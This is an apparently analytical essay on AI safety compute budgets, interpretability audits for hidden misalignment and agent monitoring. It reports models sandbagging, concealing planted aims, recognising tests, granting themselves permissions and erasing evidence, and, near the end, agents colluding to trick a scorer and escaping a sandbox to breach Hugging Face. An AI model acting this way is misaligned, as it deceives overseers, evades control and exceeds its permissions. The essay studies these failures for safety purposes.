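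The team also lost its influence within the company. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its compute. Five said access to chips worsened after the dispute, though another said the team had been short of chips from the start.

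Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That is a defensible view of where safety research gets results, but it meant that OpenAI was putting less into the scenario it had created the team for.

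In 2024, after the team had ended, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period", that this had always covered safety efforts across the company, and that it was still keeping the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, and AI safety is a much wider category, in which a company could include the filters on a chatbot it already sells. Outside readers had also understood the compute to be for the team. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira, for example, described it that way within weeks of the announcement (Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*).

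In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* that the team had received only 1–2% of the compute.

### What 20% could have meant

The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", which fixed the amount in July 2023. Many people understood it as a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would run, which would have been much more because the company's compute kept growing. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI.

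Let C be the computing that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do in a year. If the company used C in the first year and its compute then tripled annually, it would use C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C over the four years. Kahn's source said that nobody told the team how to calculate its 20%. It might have meant 20% of C in each of the four years, or 5% of C a year, for a four-year total of 20% of C.

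| Meaning of "20%" | Compute over four years | Share of the four-year total | Share of the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 8C | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of C in every year | 0.8C | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of C in every year | 0.2C | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The largest of these amounts is forty times the smallest. The exact growth rate makes little difference to this conclusion. Even if OpenAI's compute had only doubled each year, 20% of C in every year would have been just 5% of the total. The true shares may be lower than in the table, because Josh You's figure is for spending, and newer chips do more computing per dollar. They would be higher if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If those orders made C three times as large as the first year's use, the 2% in the table would become 6%.

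The timing is also awkward. If the team had received 20% of C every year, it would have started with a fifth of the company's compute, while it was still hiring and choosing its projects. By the fourth year, when OpenAI's models would be closest to the kind the team was preparing for, it would have had less than 1%.

The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1–2% falls short of both 20% and 5% in the first year. It fits another possibility that Kahn's source raised, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth. If OpenAI had delivered 1% of C in each of the first three years, it would have to deliver 17% of C in the last, which would be only about 0.6% of the compute it used that year. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise, although the team that needed the compute has not existed since 2024.

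### Anthropic's measurement

Anthropic has measured how much of its compute goes to safety but has not promised any particular share. Safety work accounted for about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the figure on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where the figure appeared, also covers how much of the company's AI research its own models perform and how well it oversees its AI agents.

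The company calculated this figure by using a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to separate safety research from other work in one week of compute use. The total excludes compute used to serve customers. A Korean summary of the measurements by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, lists two requirements for an outside check: category definitions published with the figure, and a second run of the classifier on a random sample of the work.

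Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have, so they can check figures like this one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has already had this kind of access for a study of how fast the company's research is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted details that could have helped its rivals. Evaluators may likewise be able to confirm the 6% without the public learning which projects it includes.

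A single week's measurement gives the rough size of the share and a baseline for later measurements, but it can't establish the yearly average, because large training runs come and go. Suppose a company spends 60% of its research compute on one big run for eight weeks a year, and always gives safety 15% of the rest. The safety share would be 6% during the run and 15% in the other 44 weeks, averaging almost 14% over the year. A week of heavy safety testing before a launch would instead give a figure above the yearly average. Anthropic also says it would expect its figures to shift if companies agreed to slow down together.

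A percentage also doesn't show how much work the compute can support. Josh You estimates Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at a little under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. If only a fifth of this went to AI R&D, 6% of that fifth would be about $480 million a year, more than the $433 million that Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023.

A share of current compute also grows with the company, unlike a share of its compute on a past date. Suppose a company's compute grows like OpenAI's in the table and half of it goes to research. Giving safety 6% of that half would provide 1.2C over four years, 50% more than giving it 20% of C each year.

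### What counts as safety compute

Any such percentage depends on how the company separates safety work from capability research, and much of the work serves both purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model more useful and easier to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities show a company what its model can do, and its engineers can use the results to improve the next model.

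Suppose a company spends 3% of its research compute on interpretability, 3% on tests for dangerous behaviour, 9% on training with human feedback and 85% on everything else. For the same work, it could report a safety share of 15% by counting everything that makes models safer, 6% by leaving out the feedback training, or 3% by also counting the tests as capability research.

The most detailed attempt at a definition so far comes from people who want to slow AI development by limiting the compute companies use for capability research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements. First, cutting the compute for whatever counts as capability research should slow AI progress substantially. Second, it should still do so if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the limit. Third, the definition should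 be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it applies, even when they disagree about how much a project helps capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would satisfy all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly because it lets companies put their remaining compute into safety. It also lets customers use the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They do not think anyone can draw the line exactly, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. Work that uses very little compute hardly matters either way. If this definition is still too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work.

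*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also counts any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it improves safety too. In its hypothetical disclosure, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability R&D and 4% on other R&D. These are shares of all the company's compute, including chips that serve customers or sit idle. As a share of research compute alone, other R&D is about 6%, the same as Anthropic's figure, though the two categories may not cover the same projects. The disclosure lists monitoring for misuse separately, at another 4%, so a company that counted monitoring as safety research could report 8% of all its compute.

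This caution suits a limit on capability research, because a company would gain by passing capability research off as safety work. It is less suitable for judging whether a safety programme is large enough, because it leaves out feedback training and other mixed work that may reduce the danger. Strict and generous counts give a rough minimum and maximum for safety compute. Publishing both would show how much of a company's safety effort is work it would probably do anyway to improve its products.

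### A large research effort in a short time

OpenAI created Superalignment for a scenario in which aligning superintelligent systems takes a lot of research and there are only a few years to do it. The company planned four years of work, but the team lasted ten months, about a fifth of that time. If the plan was 20% of C in the first year and the team got 1–2%, it received 5–10% of the planned compute. A hedge that needs time and compute in fixed proportions would then have had a deliverable share of at most 10%. Among interpretations that spread the compute evenly, the most favourable to OpenAI has 5% of C due each year. Time is then the scarcest component, and the share is about 20%.

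The team lost these resources in fairly ordinary business conditions. In the scenario it was preparing for, competition for chips would be fiercer, so the team would be more likely to lose compute just when it needed it most. Nothing in the arrangement protected the team from this, because managers could change the budget every quarter and the team's influence depended on one person.

Anthropic's 6% would also be small in a short crisis if the share didn't rise. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company has a lead of two to nine months. Over six months, 6% of a company's research compute is what all its researchers use in about 11 days. If the company raised the share to 60%, safety research would get as much compute as all its researchers use in three and a half months. Nobody knows how much would be enough, but a company in this position would probably need to expand its safety work several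 times over within weeks.

A safety programme might also have less time than planned. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of this to AI itself. If progress continues at the doubled pace, a programme that must finish before models reach a certain level of capability has half the time its planners would have allowed in 2025. Doubling its compute would make up for this only where researchers can run experiments in parallel, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

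A modest share of compute for safety in normal times may therefore be reasonable if the company can expand it quickly. Getting the chips is the easy part, because the company already has them and can stop other work. But someone needs the authority to reassign them while a rival is catching up, a problem that proposals for a guaranteed minimum share try to solve in advance. The safety teams also need enough good projects ready to use ten times their normal compute.

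### Whether compute is the limit

Some people think safety research mainly lacks staff and ideas, in which case its share of compute matters much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic warned that the 6% does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the most capable models. A researcher who examines an existing model, for example, doesn't have to train it again.

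There is some evidence that resources other than compute run short. In May 2026 Anthropic recorded in its public roadmap that it had moved the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September. It had decided to focus "the relevant resources" on a different goal, which it expected to improve safety more. The company didn't specify whether these resources were people, money or chips, but one of the ideas under study was to isolate its networks, which probably requires engineers more than processors.

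A shortage of ideas would be harder to fix. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capability research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. Capability research gets clearer feedback, because researchers can usually tell whether a change raised a model's score, and it relies more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's work and a highly uncertain model. But its reasoning fits the target scenario, where researchers would have to judge whether a very capable model is aligned without a reliable score.

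An experiment at Anthropic shows how much the type of problem matters. The company gave nine AI agents an open-ended safety research problem, and they proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. A safety research budget of $480 million a year could pay for about 500 such projects every week. Probably no one has 500 new safety problems a week with such a clear measure of success, or enough people to check the answers.

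That sum suggests that compute is not the limit, at least for problems that are cheap to test. The same experiment suggests why it may become the limit later. When agents do the research, the company can get more research labour by running more agents, which takes compute. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reports. A safety team that used to lack staff could then lack the chips to run its agents and the experiments they propose.

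Greenblatt expects this for AI research in general. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, he argues that compute becomes a larger and larger bottleneck as AI speeds up research labour, so that each further doubling loses more to the shortage of compute than the one before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

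*research progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45*

With this formula, ten times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress if compute stays the same, and ten times the progress if compute also grows tenfold. Tadepalli applies the model to METR's study, which attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. He argues that the company would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. Once he allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

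The model describes progress in AI software, and safety research may depend less on compute. If safety research followed the same formula, raising its share of research compute from 6% to 20% with no extra labour would increase progress by about 70%. If the exponent on compute were 0.2 instead, the increase would be about 27%. Either gain would be worthwhile, but to make a small programme several times as large, a company would also have to add labour, from people or AI agents.

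Superalignment provides the most direct evidence that a lack of compute can hold back safety research. Its roughly 25 researchers asked for chips to run projects they had in mind and did not get them. A company could check its own records of compute requests and usage to see which resource limits its safety work. Frequent refusals would suggest a shortage of compute, and an allocation that teams regularly left unused would suggest a shortage of staff or ideas. Anthropic's 6% is compatible with both, because it covers only the compute that safety teams used, not what they asked for.

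## Interpretability as protection against hidden misalignment

A shortage of ideas would do the most damage in interpretability, because researchers would have hardly any other evidence in the scenario it is meant for. There, a model behaves well in every test while pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. It may recognise tests, or behave well everywhere until it gets an opportunity worth taking. Its answers and actions look like an honest model's, so only its internal workings could reveal its aim. In 2023 Anthropic described such a model as "playing along" even with honeypots, which are tests that tempt a system to misbehave. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers might tell you something, but you couldn't rely on them.

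Most misalignment is easier to find than the hidden kind. Ordinary testing can catch a model that deletes files or lies to its testers, and monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch one that writes its plans down. Interpretability is meant to protect against the misalignment that these methods miss.

### What an audit would have to deliver

An alignment audit checks whether a model has harmful aims or habits. For interpretability to protect against hidden misalignment, an audit would have to detect hidden aims with a known error rate, work on the newest model, and finish before the company decides on a release. Somebody would also need the authority to act on the result.

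The error rate matters because most audits will presumably find nothing, and the company has to decide how much that should reassure it. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden aim. If the audit would find such an aim 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability only to 8.6%. For a clean result to lower it below 1%, the audit would have to find about 91% of hidden aims.

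False alarms also weaken an audit's result. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden aim. If an audit catches 90% of them but also flags 20% of honest models, only a third of the models it flags have a hidden aim. A company in a hurry could then dismiss an alarm with some justification.

### How researchers read a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to work out what the activations represent.

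A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. Probes take little compute, but researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for.

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns without labeled data to break activations down into such patterns. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. By those estimates, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

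A *circuit* is a group of features that work together in steps. For example, when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". By April 2025, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

The newest of the main tools describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The description earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The training requires no labels, and an auditor can read the descriptions directly.

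### Searches for planted objectives

Researchers have no natural example of a model with a proven hidden aim, so they deliberately give a model such an aim and ask other people or AI agents to find it.

| What researchers planted | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A drive to exploit flaws in how training scores answers (2025) | Four teams of people | Three teams found it |
| Deliberate underperformance in two of five models (December 2025) | Three or four people, 240 hours of work in all | Right about one model, later about two |
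| Open sabotage in three of five models (January 2026) | One researcher with an AI agent, two hours | Right about all five |
| One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models (February 2026) | An AI agent | Found in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
| The same drive as in 2025 (May 2026) | An AI agent without the training data | Found in 12–15% of runs with natural language autoencoders, under 3% without |

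For the 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide this. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model put chocolate into its recipes. The teams had to find the single motive behind dozens of such habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

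AI agents have since played the same game. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an Anthropic agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools that won 42% of the time. It won only 13% under standard settings, according to a summary of the paper. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success in these earlier games depended heavily on the training data, which contained the invented documents. In their own tests, agents that could search only the relevant part of the data often looked for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, but a real hidden aim might not come from any document.

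The May 2026 experiment therefore withheld the training data from the agent, which could still talk to the model and use interpretability tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the success rates shown in the table. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They identified individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

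This is probably the best evidence so far that a tool can read a motive from a model's activations. But a typical winning agent first got the model to do something odd, then read the activations around it. In the target scenario, the model does nothing odd during the audit. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual habits but never the motive. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to guess the layer.

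If a company ran the agent 15 times, and each run had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one run would find the aim about 91% of the time. But a wrong choice of layer would make all the runs fail together. On average, only about two of the 15 reports would be right. In the experiment, a grader that knew the answer picked out the correct reports, but a company would have to do so without knowing it.

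*AuditBench* covers many more models but shows a smaller benefit from interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was correct. The best tool, which did not read activations, used another model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue. The continuations often revealed the planted behaviour.

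Tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One of these tools pushed models towards honesty, but they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. On the hardest models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

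This looks like wrong-way risk, because a model that conceals its aims better makes interpretability more necessary and, in this experiment, also made the tools less useful. A company that tested the tools only on models that conceal their aims less well would overestimate the tools' deliverable share. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may use the same tools more effectively.

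### False alarms and unspoken aims

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included honest models, run by researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly in a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. One team trained two sandbaggers and three honest models, and another team had to tell them apart.

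After 160 hours of work, the auditors had wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that the opposing team had given some models. The auditors then had 80 more hours in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved honest models as well, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer could use this training to undo sandbagging without detecting it, but there may be no similar way to remove a hidden aim. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

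Auditors did far better when the models didn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two honest ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher then read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly, while the agent's own summary and scores identified only one saboteur. The audit looked only at behaviour, so the result suggests that a company doesn't need interpretability to catch a saboteur that doesn't hide.

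Some models only partly reveal their motives, which places them between open sabotage and the target scenario. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answer medical questions. An auditing agent that used only conversation did much better at finding biases that the models mentioned in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Conversation alone therefore works worst for the biases that models don't mention, which are the closest to the target scenario.

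Aims planted by training may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training to plant an aim changes a small and readable part of a model, while an aim that developed gradually could be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues expect that models deliberately trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose) may be harder to detect than models that come to sandbag by accident, partly because the trained ones don't reason about sandbagging in writing.

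### Interpretability in the 2026 releases

Anthropic now uses these tools before it releases models. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

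The audit of Claude Mythos Preview came closer to hidden misalignment. An early version found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the tool described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The tool explained an action already visible in the record. With Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used it to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about how a grader would score its work, although neither the task nor the answer mentioned a grader. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 showed internal signs of knowing that some of its destructive actions were wrong while it carried them out.

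The tools can also detect signs that a model recognises it is being tested, which it must do to behave well only during tests. The descriptions suggested such recognition on 26% of the problems in one coding test and in 16% of the runs in another, where the models might destroy files. In the second test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in ordinary use was under 1%. When researchers made test questions more realistic, the measured awareness generally fell, as expected if the measure works.

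But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is not calibrated, so the 26% figure is useful mainly for comparison with other tests. In one test, the measure fell below the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test. They had read only 50 randomly chosen positions in answers thousands of word fragments long. If a thought that reveals suspicion appears at one position in a thousand, reading 50 positions will find it about 5% of the time.

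Reading every position would take a lot of compute, because the tool writes hundreds of word fragments for each one. At 300 per position, a full reading of a 2,000-fragment answer would produce 600,000. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring positions. This helped to reveal that a model was inventing facts, because the signs appeared throughout the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word was most visible at a single position. Averaging might also hide a brief thought about escaping control.

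The descriptions can also be false. Some include phrases that do not appear in the text the model read, and a false claim about the model's motives would be harder to catch than an invented phrase. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies the reconstruction test as a cause, because it checks whether a description contains enough information but does not penalise false additions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that some earlier tests of such tools were too easy, because an investigator could pass them by reading the conversation alone.

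Bazzani and Mossing made the claims more accurate by rewarding true ones near the end of training. They also cite a study in which such tools were no better than the conversation itself at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation because the auditor in the target scenario wants to know what the model would do after the test.

Anthropic builds the tool from copies of the model it wants to read, so a very different model needs a new tool. An old tool can still be somewhat useful on a slightly altered model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the tool's descriptions named the word at 14–27% of positions. A company that releases a new model every few weeks could reuse its tools on minor updates, but it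 would have less time to build and check a new tool for a major new model.

### Who can act on the result

The researcher in the sabotage game, Sam Bowman, does similar work in Anthropic's real audits. He wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs, which suggests that he has influence over a release but not a veto. He was also more than 97% sure that the models were saboteurs, and he would have a much weaker case with a list of descriptions that may be false.

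Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that its models show across most situations. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability therefore supports only part of the argument. The report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", more because of incidents in tests of its models' hacking abilities than because of any reading of their activations.

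METR largely agreed that the risk was low but thought the main reason was the models' limited abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. An outside reviewer on these terms can advise the company but cannot stop a release, and can publish a warning only if the company agrees.

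### Goals, dates and the size of the effort

In April 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The deadline is less than a month away if that means the start of 2027, and the end of next year if it means any time in 2027. Success rates of 12–15% without training data, and about 22% on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, are far short of that goal.

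Amodei also described a more ambitious goal, an "MRI for AI" that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He bet that the field would reach it within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he said that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the MRI would be ready at least three years after the systems it might be needed for. He suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. Even a full two years would not close the gap unless the lead also sped up the research.

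Few public figures show the size of the effort. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for 80,000 Hours, writes that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. The paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors, a rough indication of how many people one large project at Anthropic takes. The company's 6% figure for safety compute does not show how much goes to interpretability. In 2025 Amodei said that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had some interpretability work and urged them to put more resources into it. Without budgets or staff numbers, outsiders can judge the effort only by its results.

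### Full understanding or partial tools

In 2023 Anthropic called interpretability a "big, risky bet". It hoped to understand models well enough to review them like computer code, so that it could find unsafe parts or provide strong guarantees of safety. Such a guarantee requires understanding nearly all of a model, because an auditor who understands 60% of it can't rule out a hidden aim in the other 40%. Most of the protection therefore comes near the end of the work, so people who want full understanding have reason to want a much larger effort.

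Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once shared this ambition but now thinks its strongest version is probably dead. Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from reverse engineering to problems where it could make measurable progress. Researchers choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem and try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning or training a probe. They develop more complicated methods only if those fail. In a talk that December, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where a simple adjustment to the activations worked better than more complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

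His approach assumes diminishing returns, with simple methods bringing most of the benefit. Amodei seems to agree in part, writing that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter" and that every advance makes a good outcome more likely. But the MRI-like tool he describes would be valuable mainly once it was reliable.

Critics of the change doubt that researchers can plan important discoveries this way. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Nanda's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. This view of discovery is closest to the unknown threshold in the worked example, where each extra unit of effort is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay, objects that researchers may improve their score on a chosen task without understanding the model any better.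 Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a similar problem in alignment testing, where researchers can't easily tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests.

The experiments suggest that the shape of the curve depends on how a company uses interpretability. If the company uses it as an alarm, a tool that finds only some hidden aims still reduces the risk. With a 10% chance of a hidden aim, an audit that finds 15% of such aims lowers the risk to 8.5%, and one that finds 30% lowers it to 7%, provided that the company can confirm the finding and acts on it. Nanda's approach suits this use, and the discoveries in Anthropic's audits show that it already has value.

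Current interpretability tools find far too few hidden aims for a company to use a clean result as grounds for release. The audit in the earlier example needed to find about 91% of them. On the easiest models in *AuditBench*, the tool that had models continue fragments of text came close, at 86.6%, but it does not read activations. The tools that read or alter activations averaged 46.9% on the same models.

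A larger effort with the same methods might still fail. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved during the first fifth of training, but after that some stopped improving and others got worse, even as the reconstructions became more accurate. More compute made the tool better at its training task but sometimes worse at auditing. Better training objectives would probably help more, but finding them depends on researchers having good ideas.

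More funding could pay for a better measurement of the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 91% of planted aims, auditors would have to find 32 in a row, and they would need a similar set of honest models to measure false alarms. *AuditBench* already has 56 models with planted behaviours, so a test of this size is affordable. But it would measure the error rate only for planted aims, and nobody yet knows how closely those resemble aims that a model acquires by accident.

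## Monitoring and containing AI agents after the 2026 break-ins

A model that has passed an audit may still be misaligned, and a model in training has not been audited yet. Monitoring and containment limit what such models can do. These measures are meant for a scenario in which capable AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser) act against their instructions inside the developer's own systems. The developer has to catch and stop them before they do serious harm.

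To stop an agent's bad action, a company must monitor the activity, recognise it as bad and respond in time, so the chances of the three steps multiply. If a company monitors 90% of what its agents do, recognises 80% of the bad actions it monitors, and stops 70% of those in time, it stops only about half of all bad actions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of this kind of risk in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. A version of the scenario took place at OpenAI less than four months after the assessment period ended.

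### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. Agents escaped and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

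Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat in the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to a count by METR and Redwood Research (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. That motive is petty compared with those people usually worry about, but it was enough to make hundreds of agents work together against their instructions.

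The agents also acted quickly. More than 50 posted on the message board within a few hours of the first message, and after one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. OpenAI's staff were much slower. The agents had used similar boards in training since May. 日本時事新聞 reports that staff began treating trouble with an internal service as a security incident on 5 July, three days before an agent set up the July board. The agents were still active on 13 July, eight days after that response began, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

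OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Outsiders know a good deal about how the agents behaved but much less about why the safeguards failed to stop them. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, according to beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of their report. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's plan for fixing them.

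### What OpenAI added

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored agents that its staff used and the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company did not monitor every training run or other use of a model with tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a newer model that may be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

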